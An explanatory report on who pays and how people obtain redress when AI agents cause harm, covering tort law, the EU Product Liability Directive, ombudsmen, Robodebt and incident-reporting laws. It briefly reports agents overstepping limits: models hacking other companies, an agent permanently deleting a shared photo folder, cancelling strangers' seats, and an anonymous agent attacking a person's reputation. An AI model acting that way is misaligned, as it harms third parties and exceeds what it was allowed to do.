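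No ruling described here decides who pays when an agent's action harms a stranger. *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (PYMNTS, June 2026) called the question of who is responsible for harm to consumers wide open. By August, OpenAI and Anthropic models had hacked other companies, and *When a rogue AI agent hacks a company, who is liable?* (Stan, 2026) found no clear answer for those victims either.

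### How often harmed people are paid

Compensation seems to be rare. *What Comes After Harm?* (Xiao, Zou and colleagues, 2025) examined responses to 1,060 incidents in the AIAAIC repository, a public collection of AI harms based mainly on news reports. It found some form of acknowledgement in 54 per cent of incidents and some attempt to establish responsibility in 47 per cent. Only 15 per cent led to a remedy, and 28 per cent led to a reform such as a change to the product or the law. The table shows some of the responses.

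| Response | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Public statement by the responsible party | 541 | 51% |
| Investigation | 357 | 34% |
| Legal action started | 176 | 17% |
| Fines and other penalties | 114 | 11% |
| Compensation | 65 | 6% |

The 15 per cent figure overstates how many victims received anything, because it includes fines, which generally go to the state. People who hadn't used the AI system seem to do especially badly. They started legal action in only 27 incidents.

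The true rate of compensation could be higher, since companies often settle privately and many of the lawsuits were still running. It could also be lower, because newspapers tend to report dramatic cases, where companies face more pressure to pay. An AI model did most of the classification and got 13 per cent of the responses wrong in a check against human coders. The count of 65 is therefore uncertain, but errors of that size are unlikely to explain why statements were eight times as common as payments. The incidents date from before December 2024, so few of them involved agents.

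### What the harmed person has to prove

Suppose a woman keeps family photos in an online folder that she shares with her brother. He asks his agent to free up space, and it permanently deletes the folder. She pays a recovery firm €1,200 to get back half the photos. She could base a claim on any of four legal ideas.

| Basis | What she has to prove | If nobody can explain the deletion |
|---|---|---|
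| Negligence | Someone owed her a duty of care, was careless and thereby caused the loss | She can point to a missing safeguard, but must show that it would have helped |
| Responsibility as for an employee | The agent was working for the defendant, and a person who did the same would have been at fault | The court can judge the act without knowing its cause |
| Strict liability | The defendant did something the law treats as especially dangerous, and it caused the loss | It makes little difference once a log shows that the agent did it |
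| Product liability | The product was defective, and the defect caused the loss | Very hard, unless the court presumes a defect |

A negligence claim doesn't always require an explanation of how the model works. The woman could argue that any careful developer would have made the agent move files to a recycle bin, or ask before deleting someone else's. But a careful defendant owes nothing, even if the agent does serious harm. Hawthorne, in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, therefore questions whether negligence is an adequate framework if reasonable care can't eliminate the risk to third parties. Monroy, in *How Rogue AI May Shape Corporate Liability, Responsibility*, expects, however, that juries may treat an agent's unexpected behaviour as foreseeable, and as evidence that the safeguards were inadequate.

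Causation can also be hard to prove. If a warning would have given her brother only a 40 per cent chance of noticing the mistake, she hasn't shown that the missing warning probably caused the loss, and she normally gets nothing. *Liability for AI Agents* (Herbosch, 2025) compares this to medical malpractice, where it is often uncertain whether better treatment would have helped. Some courts compensate the lost chance in such cases. Here that would be 40 per cent of €1,200, or €480. Herbosch concludes that the law of civil wrongs needs targeted changes for AI, not a complete overhaul.

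**Responsibility as for an employee** would suit business operators. An employer pays for the wrongs its staff commit at work, however carefully it chose and trained them. Schneier argues that the law should treat AI agents as agents of whoever deploys them. But this kind of liability normally requires the employee to have committed a wrong, and an AI agent can't be liable for one because it isn't a legal person. Penningtons Law's *AI liability enters the real world* reports that a UK expert taskforce has confirmed this for English law. A court could avoid this problem by asking how it would judge a person who had done the same thing. An employee who cancelled the colleague's seat without checking whose it was would have been careless, so the travel company would have to pay.

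Strict liability applies without fault, but traditionally only to unusual dangers such as explosives or wild animals. Scholars have proposed extending it to AI. A court probably wouldn't consider an agent that tidies folders unusually dangerous, though it might consider one that can break into computer networks to be so.

**Product liability** also makes the manufacturer of a defective product pay without proof of carelessness. In the US, a person harmed by a bad design often has to show that a reasonable alternative existed, while a manufacturing fault is usually enough by itself. Herbosch suggests treating inadequate training data as a manufacturing fault, which would spare the woman from having to show that a reasonable alternative design existed.

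### The EU's new Product Liability Directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) replaces product liability rules from 1985 and expressly covers software, including AI systems and cloud-based programs. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. Agents released earlier stay under the old rules, but an agent can count as a new product if a later update changes what it does in an unforeseen way and makes it riskier.

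A company counts as an agent's manufacturer if it developed the agent, sells another firm's agent under its own brand, or builds one for its own use. No one can use the directive against people who write non-commercial open-source software, such as a free agent that volunteers maintain.

If the woman sues the developer of her brother's agent, the case could go as follows:

1. She gives the court enough evidence to make her claim plausible, such as her brother's instruction and the agent's message about the deletion.
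2. The court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence. It must limit the order to what is necessary and protect trade secrets, but it can require a form that she is able to understand.
3. If the developer doesn't comply, the court presumes that the agent was defective. It does the same if she shows an obvious malfunction or a breach of mandatory safety rules, for example if the agent lacks logging that the law requires.
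4. If the case is still too complex for her to prove, the court presumes a defect, a causal link or both. She must face "excessive difficulties" and show that what she can't prove is at least likely.
5. The developer can then try to disprove whatever the court has presumed.

The fourth step is the most useful when nobody can explain an agent's action. In the preamble, the European Union adds that a claimant doesn't have to explain how the AI works, or even how its characteristics make the case hard to prove. It also says that a manufacturer that designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for harm caused by this behaviour.

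She could still lose, because an agent is defective only if it is less safe than the public is entitled to expect, and one that deletes exactly what its user asked it to delete may be safe enough. The developer also avoids liability if it proves that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available at the time. But it can't reduce what it owes her by blaming an attacker who exploited the defect, and its terms of service can't exclude her claim. She has three years to sue, starting when she knew, or should have known, about the damage, the defect and the company responsible. Small claims also become easier because the old €500 deductible for property damage disappears (Januschewsky, 2026, *Neue Produkthaftung*).

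Her rights will depend on where she lives, because each country has to write the directive into its own law. By September, only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished (Lanphear, Speier and Vandenberghe, 2026). The German parliament passed its law in October, according to a press release from the governing coalition, *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). Austria had no bill before parliament on 4 December. If her country misses the deadline, she generally can't rely on the directive against a private company. Finland and Sweden plan to drop the word "excessive" from the fourth step, which would help claimants, but Lanphear and colleagues doubt that the directive allows it.

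### The losses it leaves out

The directive provides compensation only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), property damage, the loss of data not used for work, and financial losses that result from any of these.

| Loss | Covered? |
|---|---|
| The woman's family photos | Yes, including the cost of recovering them |
| The same photos, with a free backup | Probably not, because she has lost no money |
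| A freelancer's client files | No, because she uses them for work |
| The PocketOS database | No, because it belongs to a company |
| The colleague's replacement ticket and hotel | No, because he lost only money |
| The nurse's flat, if the agent discriminated | No |
| The attack on Scott Shambaugh's reputation | No, unless it caused a recognised psychological injury |

Agents mostly buy, refuse, publish and cancel things, so the harm they do will often fall in the lower half of this table. People harmed in these ways can't use the directive's presumptions, although they need them just as much. They can still sue under other laws, such as national rules on negligence, discrimination or data protection.

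The AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in 2022, would have helped some of them. It covered fault-based claims against both operators and developers, and left national law to decide which losses counted. Courts could have ordered disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems and, in some cases, presumed that the defendant's fault caused what the AI did. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025, so the colleague has to rely on ordinary negligence law and may have to prove both fault and causation without such help. The proposal might not have helped him much, because he would still have had to establish fault and a booking agent is probably not high-risk.

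The European Parliament debated the subject again in October 2026. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, reports that Socialist and Green members called for new liability rules, and that one of them compared AI to an exploding phone charger. Arba Kokalari, a centre-right member, replied that the AI Act already provided a full rulebook. The Commission's technology chief had also called the Act sufficient for autonomous agents, according to Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*. These claims don't really answer the case for liability rules, because the Act lets authorities fine companies but gives harmed people no right to compensation.

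### Caps, arbitration and insurance

Contracts can reduce what a liable company pays. *Who Pays When Your AI Agent Signs the Wrong Check?* (Goryachev, 2026) cites an insurance industry report which found that standard contracts with AI vendors cap damages at 12 months of fees. A shop that pays $500 a month for an agent could recover at most $6,000 from the vendor. If the shop has to compensate its customers for $40,000 in losses caused by the agent's mistake, it bears the other $34,000 itself.

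Many terms also contain arbitration clauses, which often ban group claims as well as lawsuits. This matters when thousands of people have each lost $50. The European directive overrides liability caps, but only for the losses it covers. According to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026), the directive covers harm to people but not lost money, and JPMorgan makes customers bear the losses caused by its own AI agent.

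A cap or an arbitration clause should not normally bind an outsider like the colleague, who never accepted the travel company's terms. But a cap on what the travel company can recover from its supplier can still hurt him indirectly, if the company can't afford to pay him from its own funds.

Insurance would reduce that risk, but ordinary policies have large gaps. General liability insurance typically covers injuries and damage to physical property, and often excludes data. The colleague's loss is purely financial, so it would usually need a different policy, such as professional liability cover. Since January 2026, US insurers have also been able to use standard wording to exclude generative AI from general liability policies. Operators should get written confirmation that their insurance covers actions no employee approved.

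Insurers have reason to be cautious, because they have few past claims to base prices on and one faulty update to a popular model could cause losses at thousands of customers on the same day. Even a good policy pays only what the operator legally owes, so it doesn't help someone who can't prove their case.

### Compensation funds

A fund can pay people when there is nobody to sue. In many countries, motorists' premiums finance a fund for victims of uninsured or unidentified drivers. A similar fund could help people harmed by an agent whose operator is anonymous, as Shambaugh was. The Product Liability Directive allows member states to set up compensation schemes, preferably without public money, for cases where no one is liable or the liable company is insolvent. But such a scheme would cover only damage from defective products, so the colleague would still get nothing unless his country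 chose to cover more.

The cost might be modest. If agents in a country take a billion actions a month and one in 100,000 causes an uncompensated loss averaging €300, the fund would pay out €3 million a month. A levy of 0.3 cents per action would cover this, excluding administration. Nobody knows the real rates. The fund would need evidence that an agent caused the harm, or it would attract false claims. A flat levy would make careful operators pay for careless ones, so the fund could charge more to operators with many upheld claims against them. It could also recover its payments from any operator it manages to identify.

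### Should the developer, the operator or the user pay?

The best argument for making the operator pay is that it chose to use the agent and decided what the agent could access. It is also usually the easiest party for an outsider to find. The chairman of the US Federal Trade Commission has refused to treat agents as independent actors, and Brinsa expects responsibility to fall on whoever wrote the instructions, granted the authority and controlled the evidence. However, an operator can't inspect or repair the model, and a single large claim could bankrupt a small one.

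The developer can fix a fault for every operator at once and spread the cost of accidents across all its customers. Even OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has suggested a liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own, Stanciuc reports. But if developers had to pay for every loss, operators would have less reason to be careful about permissions, and a developer can't stop an operator from leaving the credentials for its live database in an unrelated file.

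Users set the task and benefit from it. It is reasonable for them to pay if they told the agent to do something harmful or ignored a clear warning. Otherwise, they are often the people who know least about what the agent might do. An office manager who only asks for a later flight, for example, may not foresee the harm the agent causes in arranging it.

The fairest arrangement for outsiders is probably to let them claim the full amount from either the operator or the developer, who would then divide the cost between themselves. The Product Liability Directive already does this when several companies are liable for the same damage. A delegating user has a weaker case for this treatment, since she chose to rely on the agent and could have set a lower spending limit.

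The brother who lost the photos is harder to classify because he is both the operator and the user. He may have no insurance, and his sister may not want to sue him. If he pays for a commercial agent, its developer can cover the loss more easily by adding a few cents to every subscription.

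## Taking an unresolved complaint to an independent body

Few people will sue over the price of a plane ticket, and an operator that refuses to reimburse one probably knows this. Complaining to an ombudsman costs less than suing and is usually free. But most ombudsmen cover a single industry or the work of government, so the help available to someone harmed by an agent depends largely on who was running the agent.

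### How the Financial Ombudsman Service works

The UK's Financial Ombudsman Service settles disputes between financial firms and their customers. A complaint goes through five steps:

1. The customer complains to the firm, which normally has eight weeks to send its final answer.
2. If the answer is unsatisfactory or late, the customer can go to the ombudsman service free of charge, usually within six months of the answer. They don't need a lawyer.
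3. An investigator gathers evidence from both sides and gives a view on who should win. Most disputes end here.
4. If either side disagrees, an ombudsman considers the case afresh. The ombudsman may send out a provisional decision for comment before making a final one.
5. The customer accepts or rejects the final decision. If they accept it in time, it binds the firm and a court can enforce it. If they reject it, they can still sue.

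An ombudsman can award up to £455,000 for events since April 2019, according to the Financial Ombudsman Service. Someone who accepts an award probably can't sue for the rest of their loss.

The Financial Ombudsman Service received 214,600 complaints in the year to March 2026, down from 305,700 the year before, and upheld 30 per cent, according to its *Financial Ombudsman resolved more than 220,000 cases in the last year*. For April to June 2026, it reported 53,600 cases and an uphold rate of 26 per cent, or 30 per cent excluding complaints about commission on car loans. It closed about half of its cases within three months of starting to investigate.

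Firms fund the Financial Ombudsman Service, which charges them £680 per case, even when the customer wins nothing, and collects another £86 million a year through a levy (Financial Ombudsman Service, 2026). A firm that faces a £200 claim therefore saves money by paying it, which helps customers with small claims whether or not those claims are good. Some professional representatives have sent in AI-written submissions of about 200 pages. Representatives now pay £80 for a case they win and £260 for one they lose, and when they lose, the firm's fee drops to £500.

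If the student with the $1,900 ticket lived in the UK, she could complain to the ombudsman about her bank, but probably not about the company behind the agent, because it isn't a financial firm. Outsiders have even less access, but since 2019, people tricked by a fraudster into sending money have been able to complain about the bank that received it, even though they were never its customers. An ombudsman scheme for agents could accept complaints from outsiders in the same way.

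### Upholding a complaint without explaining the software

An ombudsman must decide what is "fair and reasonable in all the circumstances of the case", a legal test that the UK government plans to narrow. The ombudsman considers the law, the regulator's rules, codes of practice and good industry practice, and no one has to work out how a model reached its answer.

One example is the Financial Ombudsman Service's decision *DRN-5826587*, about the bank NatWest. A customer, Mr O, asked to add £45,000 to his mortgage. NatWest's automated credit scoring turned him down, and the bank told him he would have to wait three to six months to reapply. He borrowed the money elsewhere, which he said cost him over £13,000 extra. The service's investigator rejected his complaint, but the ombudsman upheld part of it.

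The ombudsman accepted that NatWest could keep its lending criteria from Mr O, because competitors would like to see them. But the bank had to show the ombudsman service why it had refused him, and it said it had no information on that. It also had not let a person reassess the application. Those two failures were enough for the ombudsman to uphold the complaint, even though nobody had found out why the software refused him.

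Mr O received £500 for distress and inconvenience. The ombudsman wouldn't make NatWest pay his borrowing costs, because a proper review would probably also have ended in refusal, since his credit card debt appeared to have more than doubled between his two applications. The award is smaller than the fee the service now charges for a case, so it gives a bank little reason to keep better records. If the ombudsman had presumed that the loan would have been approved and required NatWest to prove otherwise, Mr O might have received thousands of pounds. That presumption would have been too generous here, but it could be right where the operator's missing record is the only reason for doubt.

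The service can also consider evidence that the complainant never sees. In the Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-5971646*, Starling Bank refused a man a business account and said its processes didn't allow a manual review. The bank gave the service its reasons in confidence. The ombudsman concluded that the refusal was a mistake and awarded £100, but the man still didn't learn the reasons. Confidential evidence lets a firm explain a decision without revealing trade secrets to the complainant, but the complainant can't correct a false statement they haven't read.

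A fresh decision by a person can be worth more than either award. In the Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-5242765*, Bank of Scotland didn't know why its automated system had declined a credit card application. The bank reviewed the application by hand, and the applicant's appeal succeeded before the ombudsman service was involved.

None of these decisions changed the software. The Starling ombudsman noted that only the regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), could make a bank change its systems. In the Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-5705998*, an HSBC customer asked the service to consider how automated systems affect consumers generally, and the ombudsman said it had no authority to do so. Another man lost his case at the ombudsman service after a bank refused him credit, then complained to the FCA about banks' use of "bots". According to the Financial Regulators Complaints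 Commissioner's *202400399* (2024), the FCA treated this as a complaint about its own rules, which is not the same as investigating the bank's software.

These cases all involved automated scoring, not agents. In a submission to an FCA review, the Financial Ombudsman Service (2026) reported very few complaints about firms' use of AI. It asked the FCA to clarify what records firms should keep, and how they should handle a dispute in which a consumer's agent dealt directly with a firm's chatbot.

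### What the 2026 reforms change

The service has had more power to dismiss complaints since 1 October 2026. According to the Financial Ombudsman Service's *Modernising the Redress System* (2026), it can dismiss a complaint if, for example, the complainant suffered no financial loss, material distress or material inconvenience, or if some of the people with a joint interest haven't consented. In the booking case, a consent rule like this could let the manager block her colleague's complaint. He could reply that each of them had a separate interest in their own seat, a distinction the service already draws.

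From 2027, a caseworker will receive a complaint only once it is ready to investigate. Missing information currently delays the first assessment by more than three weeks on average. But about a quarter of survey respondents said earlier requests for information could make them less likely to complain. An ombudsman handling complaints about AI agents should be particularly careful about requiring information before a caseworker receives the complaint, because the operator holds most of the evidence.

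The Financial Services and Markets Bill would set a ten-year time limit for complaints and tie the "fair and reasonable" test more closely to the FCA's rules. New Law Journal's *Financial Ombudsman to return to its roots* reports that a firm would satisfy the test if it had met its obligations under the relevant rules. The bill was at committee stage in the House of Commons in late November 2026, according to UK Parliament's *Financial Services and Markets Bill [HL]* (2026).

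The change would give firms certainty about what the ombudsman expects, but it could disadvantage people harmed by agents because regulators write rules slowly. An ombudsman can currently consider whether a careful bank would have let its agent do something, even if no rule mentions agents. After the change, more would depend on whether a general rule covers the case, such as the FCA's requirement that firms deliver good outcomes for customers.

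### Robodebt and an ombudsman who missed the main question

Public ombudsmen investigate government bodies. They can usually only recommend a remedy, but many can open an investigation without a complaint. They need that power when one system repeats an error thousands of times, because each victim sees only their own case.

Australia's Robodebt scheme is the best-known example of such an error. From 2015 to 2019 the government used it to find and recover overpaid welfare benefits. The scheme used simple arithmetic, not AI, dividing a person's annual income from tax records by the 26 fortnights in a year and comparing the result with the income the person had reported each fortnight.

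Suppose a woman was unemployed for 13 fortnights and correctly reported no income while she received benefits. She then found a job and earned A$2,000 a fortnight for the rest of the year, A$26,000 in total. The scheme averaged this over the whole year and treated her as having earned A$1,000 in every fortnight, including those when she had no job. She then had to explain the difference, perhaps with payslips from several years earlier. If she couldn't, she received a debt notice.

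The government unlawfully claimed about A$1.76 billion from roughly 433,000 people. It collected more than A$750 million from almost 400,000 people, according to Canberra Daily's *Revealed secret robodebt scandal report made public*. When it agreed to refund the money in 2020, it counted about 470,000 debts.

After many complaints, the Commonwealth Ombudsman's office opened an investigation in early 2017. It examined the letters, the online system, the help available to people who couldn't use it and the accuracy of the calculations. In its April report, the office criticised the letters and the poor support, and recommended improvements. It also accepted that the debts were accurate given the information the department had, but it didn't resolve whether the department could lawfully base a debt on an average.

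Government lawyers had advised in 2014 that averaging was inconsistent with the legislation. The ombudsman's staff drafted a passage on legality, but the acting ombudsman left it out of the report. The National Anti-Corruption Commission (2026) found that a deputy secretary had engaged in corrupt conduct by intentionally misleading the ombudsman in 2017, but it had too little admissible evidence for a prosecution.

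A Royal Commission, a public inquiry with power to compel witnesses, reported in July 2023. Albanese's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* quotes its verdict that Robodebt was "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". According to The Canberra Times' *Doubts over robodebt lawfulness should have been obvious to senior ACT public*, the commission concluded that the ombudsman's investigation "did more harm than good". The ombudsman's report had given Robodebt a "veneer of legitimacy". The scheme's supporters used the report to deflect critics, and the scheme continued for another two and a half years.

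Individual appeals didn't stop Australia's welfare department from claiming debts based only on averaged income. In 2017 a member of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal ruled several times that averaging alone couldn't prove a debt. The department didn't appeal, so these decisions stayed unpublished and other people couldn't use them. It gave up the practice only in November 2019, when it conceded in the Federal Court that one woman's debt was unlawful.

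An ombudsman who checked only whether an agent followed its instructions would repeat the mistake of 2017. If the ombudsman can't settle whether the agent's action was lawful, they should at least say in their report that the question is unresolved.

### What the Australian victims received

After the refunds, a class action settlement in 2021 added A$112 million in compensation, which the government paid out in 2022. The Royal Commission then uncovered new evidence about what officials had known, and the claimants' lawyers appealed against the settlement in September 2024. A year later the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million. Legal and administrative costs brought the total for that settlement to A$548.5 million.

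The Federal Court approved the Robodebt settlement on 23 June 2026. In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, Beach (2026) called the scheme a "fiasco in public administration". Victims had to register for this round by 6 March 2026, according to the Federal Court of Australia's *Notice of Proposed Settlement* (2025). The New Daily's *Robodebt settlement approved* (2026) reports that about 125,000 did so, which works out at an average of A$3,800 each. The number who registered is less than a third of the number from whom the government had collected money. Some of the others may not have been eligible, but a registration deadline tends to exclude people who have moved, are ill or no longer trust official letters.

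### The Dutch childcare benefits scheme

The Netherlands had a similar disaster with childcare benefits. Until 2019 its tax office accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud, often over a missing signature or a small unpaid contribution, and demanded the whole benefit back. For some families this came to tens of thousands of euros. The office used a self-learning risk model to help choose which claims to check, and nationality was one of the model's factors.

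The Dutch National Ombudsman reported on 232 of these families in August 2017, four months after the Australian report. He was much blunter, and called for compensation because the tax office had treated the families far too harshly. His judgement was better, but he could only recommend compensation, not order it, and the families waited more than two years for the first payments.

In December 2020, a few weeks before resigning over the affair, the Dutch government promised each qualifying parent €30,000, regardless of how much they had lost. Parents with larger losses could then ask for a full review of their file. After that, a committee could assess further harm, such as a lost job or home. The government also cancelled or paid off many of the parents' debts and made payments to their children.

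Nearly 70,000 parents applied by the deadline at the end of 2023, more than twice as many as the government had first expected, and about 40,000 qualified. Officials had planned to spend roughly €500 million, but by 2023 they expected the cost to exceed €5 billion. The €30,000 payments account for only about €1.2 billion of that, and the rest includes debts, further compensation and administration. Many parents waited years for their full review, and the tax office had to pay some of them penalties for missing its legal deadlines.

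A flat payment is fast, but someone still has to decide who qualifies, and a high amount attracts more applicants. Individual assessment is more accurate but becomes very slow with tens of thousands of files. If each of 70,000 files took 40 hours, the work would occupy 1,000 people for nearly two years.

Australia's refunds suggest a better first step. The government knew what it had collected from each person, so it could return the money without asking anyone to prove a loss. An operator with good records of its agent's actions could do the same. If the travel company found that its agent had wrongly cancelled 3,000 other seats, it could refund every ticket immediately, add a modest fixed sum, and assess claims individually only for the few hundred people who had lost much more. Nobody should have to give up a larger claim in return for the refund.

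### Complaining to a regulator

Regulators also take complaints, but their main job is to enforce rules. Under the GDPR, anyone who believes an organisation has misused their personal data can complain to a data protection authority free of charge. The authority must investigate to an appropriate extent. If it doesn't tell the person about progress or the outcome within three months, they can go to court. The authority can order the organisation to correct or erase data and can impose fines, but a person who wants compensation normally has to sue.

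The Dutch data protection authority fined the tax office €2.75 million in 2021 over its treatment of parents' nationality, and €3.7 million in 2022 over a blacklist of suspected fraudsters. The fines moved money from one part of the government to another, and the parents received none of it. Orders can be slow. The Austrian authority sided with CK, the woman who couldn't get a €10 phone contract, but she still had to go to court to get her explanation.

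Article 85 of the EU's AI Act offers a weaker right. *Toward empowering AI governance with redress mechanisms* (Pi and Proctor, 2025) points out that it wasn't in the first draft of the Act and welcomes it as a step towards redress. Any person or organisation with grounds to think someone has broken the Act can complain to a market surveillance authority, the national body that checks products. The complainant doesn't have to be the victim, so a consumer group could report an agent that discriminates against tenants. But the authority only has to take the complaint into account, and the Act sets no deadline for an answer and provides no compensation. Most duties for high-risk systems also don't apply until December 2027.

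| Where to complain | Who can complain | What the complainant is owed | Money for the complainant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial Ombudsman Service | Mostly customers of financial firms | A reasoned decision, unless the service dismisses the case | Up to £455,000, binding if accepted |
| Public ombudsman | People affected by a government body | Usually an answer, though the ombudsman can decline to investigate | Usually only a recommendation |
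| Data protection authority | People whose data an organisation has misused | News of progress or the outcome within three months | Normally only through a court |
| Market surveillance authority (Article 85) | Anyone with grounds to suspect a breach of the AI Act | No guaranteed decision | None |

A person can use more than one of these routes. The colleague could take his data protection complaint about the booking to an authority, but it is unclear whether any of the four bodies could order the company to pay for his ticket.

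### Proposals for an AI ombudsman

A 2022 white paper from the University of California, Berkeley's Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity proposed that anyone harmed by AI should be able to complain to the agency that oversees the system, or to sue. Route Fifty's *Make AI accountable by adding redress tools, researchers say* reports that the paper also called for an ombudsman to investigate and resolve complaints and to keep a public collection of AI incidents. It recommended letting civil society groups bring cases, since they had uncovered most of the harmful systems known at the time.

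Later proposals in Britain took up parts of this idea. In 2023 the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, suggested that the government explore an ombudsman for people affected by AI. In 2024 Lord Clement-Jones introduced a bill in the House of Lords that would have required an independent dispute resolution service for people challenging automated decisions by public authorities. The bill did not become law, and it would not have covered companies.

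No country seems to have created an ombudsman specifically for AI with the power to award compensation. *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (Adams, Adeleke et al., 2026) found that only 28 of 135 countries had set up independent oversight bodies for AI.

A reasonable argument against a separate ombudsman is that most complaints about agents are really about flights, loans, benefits or posts, which existing ombudsmen know far more about. A new body could also give operators another chance to say that a complaint belongs elsewhere. It would probably be better to let existing ombudsmen keep their cases, give them a shared technical team, and create a new scheme only for people whom no ombudsman covers, such as the colleague.

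### Operators outside the ombudsman's reach

The Financial Ombudsman Service can bind a bank because the bank needs a licence to operate in the UK. It has no such power over general AI tools, and it can't consider complaints about advice from an AI platform that the FCA doesn't regulate. *The Mills Review* (Mills, 2026), a report for the FCA, found that about 26 per cent of UK adults trust tools such as ChatGPT for financial advice, although few realise that formal routes to redress won't apply.

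A scheme for agents would need a similar condition of entry. A country could require companies that sell agents to its residents to join the scheme and name a local representative, who would receive complaints and pay awards. That would work for a foreign company with many customers in the country, but not for a foreign hobbyist.

Complaints against an anonymous operator, like the one behind MJ Rathbun, are even harder to handle. The ombudsman could require services the agent uses, such as GitHub, to pass on a complaint, preserve records and suspend the account if nobody answered. The EU's dispute bodies for social media already review platforms' decisions without knowing who posted the content, though platforms can ignore their rulings. An ombudsman with binding powers would have given Scott Shambaugh a decision on the post within weeks, but could not have got him any money unless it could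 identify the operator or draw on a compensation fund.

### Access to the agent and its records

For most individual complaints, the ombudsman needs the record of the agent's actions but doesn't need access to the model. An investigator who had the colleague's booking, the agent's tool calls and the airline's reply could decide his case in an afternoon. If the operator doesn't produce its record, the ombudsman can decide on the other evidence, as the NatWest case shows.

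To investigate a claim of discrimination or repeated errors, an ombudsman might have to run an agent hundreds of times with altered applications. This takes computing power, skilled staff and access to the version in use at the time, which few ombudsmen have. Article 77 of the AI Act offers a possible model. It helps public bodies that protect fundamental rights to obtain documentation on high-risk systems, and if the documents aren't enough, these bodies can ask the market surveillance authority to organise a test. Ireland's list of these bodies includes its general Ombudsman and its Financial Services and Pensions Ombudsman.

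People can lie to an ombudsman even when it has a legal right to the evidence they hold. In 2017 the Commonwealth Ombudsman could demand documents, but an official still misled its investigators. An AI ombudsman should therefore take logs directly from the systems that hold them, compare those logs with records from outside companies, and be able to penalise operators for false answers.

### Who should pay for it

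The Financial Ombudsman Service's charges give a rough idea of what an AI ombudsman would cost. If the service received 200,000 cases in a year and firms paid the full £680 fee for each, it would collect £136 million. The £86 million levy would bring its income to £222 million, or about £1,110 per case. At that rate, an AI ombudsman with 20,000 cases a year would need about £22 million, and perhaps more at first, because its staff would have few earlier decisions to follow.

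If taxpayers funded the scheme, careful people who never use agents would pay for operators' mistakes, and a government could cut the scheme's budget after an embarrassing report. Charging operators fees makes them pay for their own mistakes and rewards those that settle valid complaints early. However, a £680 fee could ruin someone who runs a free agent from a laptop, and a malicious complainant could extract a payment by threatening to trigger the fee.

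A levy on large developers and commercial operators could cover the fixed costs, including the technical team and cases against people who can't be found. The scheme would also charge case fees, with the first few cases each year free for small operators. The companies that pay shouldn't choose the ombudsman or be able to leave the scheme after losing a case.

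## Reporting the incident

An incident report is mainly meant to prevent a repeat, but it can also help the person already harmed, by revealing facts they couldn't have found alone.

### What a report can do for a harmed person

Suppose the travel company finds that its agent has cancelled 3,000 other people's seats, and reports this to a regulator. If the regulator makes the company contact those travellers, the colleague learns that an agent was involved, which he might otherwise never have discovered. The report is also evidence of what the company knew and when. If the agent cancels more seats a month later, those travellers can argue that the company had ample warning.

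The report doesn't get the colleague any money, because the regulator isn't settling a dispute between him and the company. He can't treat it as a confession either. *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, a guide by the law firm act legal, notes that the European Commission doesn't regard a report on one of the most powerful AI models as an admission of wrongdoing.

He therefore also has to make his own complaint, and soon, because his time limits may keep running while the regulator investigates. An operator that receives his message should open both a complaint and an incident file, and keep the complaint open until he has an answer, even if the engineers have closed the incident file.

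### Choices in designing a reporting system

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) compares reporting systems in nine US industries, including aviation, nuclear power and healthcare. Wei and Heim first describe a choice between learning from incidents and holding someone accountable for them. Few systems do both, because people report their own mistakes more readily if nobody will fine them for it, but a regulator that never fines anyone can't hold companies to account. Wei and Heim suggest that achieving both may take separate systems.

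Another choice is who can report. In a European Commission poll, 81 per cent of consumers who had a problem with a product reported it to the shop or service provider, 26 per cent to the manufacturer and 10 per cent to a government agency. A government hotline for harm caused by AI agents would probably miss most cases too, unless operators passed on the complaints they received.

The trigger for a report can be actual harm alone or can include *near misses*, events that could have caused harm but didn't. In one hospital study, 82 per cent of reported safety incidents caused no harm and fewer than 1 per cent caused major harm, so a system limited to major harm would have missed nearly all of them. For the travel company, a near miss might be a cancellation that the airline's system rejected because the booking had a second passenger.

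A reporting trigger also has to be hard to evade. Some US states used to exempt thefts of encrypted data from their breach reporting rules, and companies didn't report thefts in which the attacker had also taken the key. In states that closed this gap, consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1 per cent.

Reporting is usually mandatory for serious harm and voluntary for near misses. There is some evidence that mandatory reporting prevents harm. Wei and Heim cite research by Kesari, who found that when companies had to report data breaches to state attorneys general, complaints of identity theft fell by 10.1 per cent on average, possibly because companies became more careful.

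Whether reporters should be anonymous depends on who they are. An employee might not report unless they can stay anonymous, but investigators can't question an anonymous reporter. A harmed outsider who wants redress has to be reachable, so a confidential system, in which only the recipient knows the reporter's name, suits them better.

Finally, the recipient has to act on the report. Wei and Heim's options are sharing information with other organisations, publishing it, auditing the company and taking regulatory action, but they do not include compensation.

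### What the laws require

The table compares the main legal duties with a public register, the AI Incident Database.

| Scheme | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Must anyone tell the victim? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | A high-risk system leads to death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of fundamental rights law | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement | National market surveillance authority | No |
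| EU AI Act, Article 55 | A serious incident involving one of the most powerful general-purpose models | "Without undue delay" | The EU's AI Office | No |
| California, SB 53 | Injury or death after a developer loses control of a model or someone tampers with or steals it; catastrophic harm; some dangerous deception by a model | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | The state's Office of Emergency Services; the police or another safety agency in the urgent cases | No |
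| New York, RAISE Act | Similar to California's | 72 hours | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | No |
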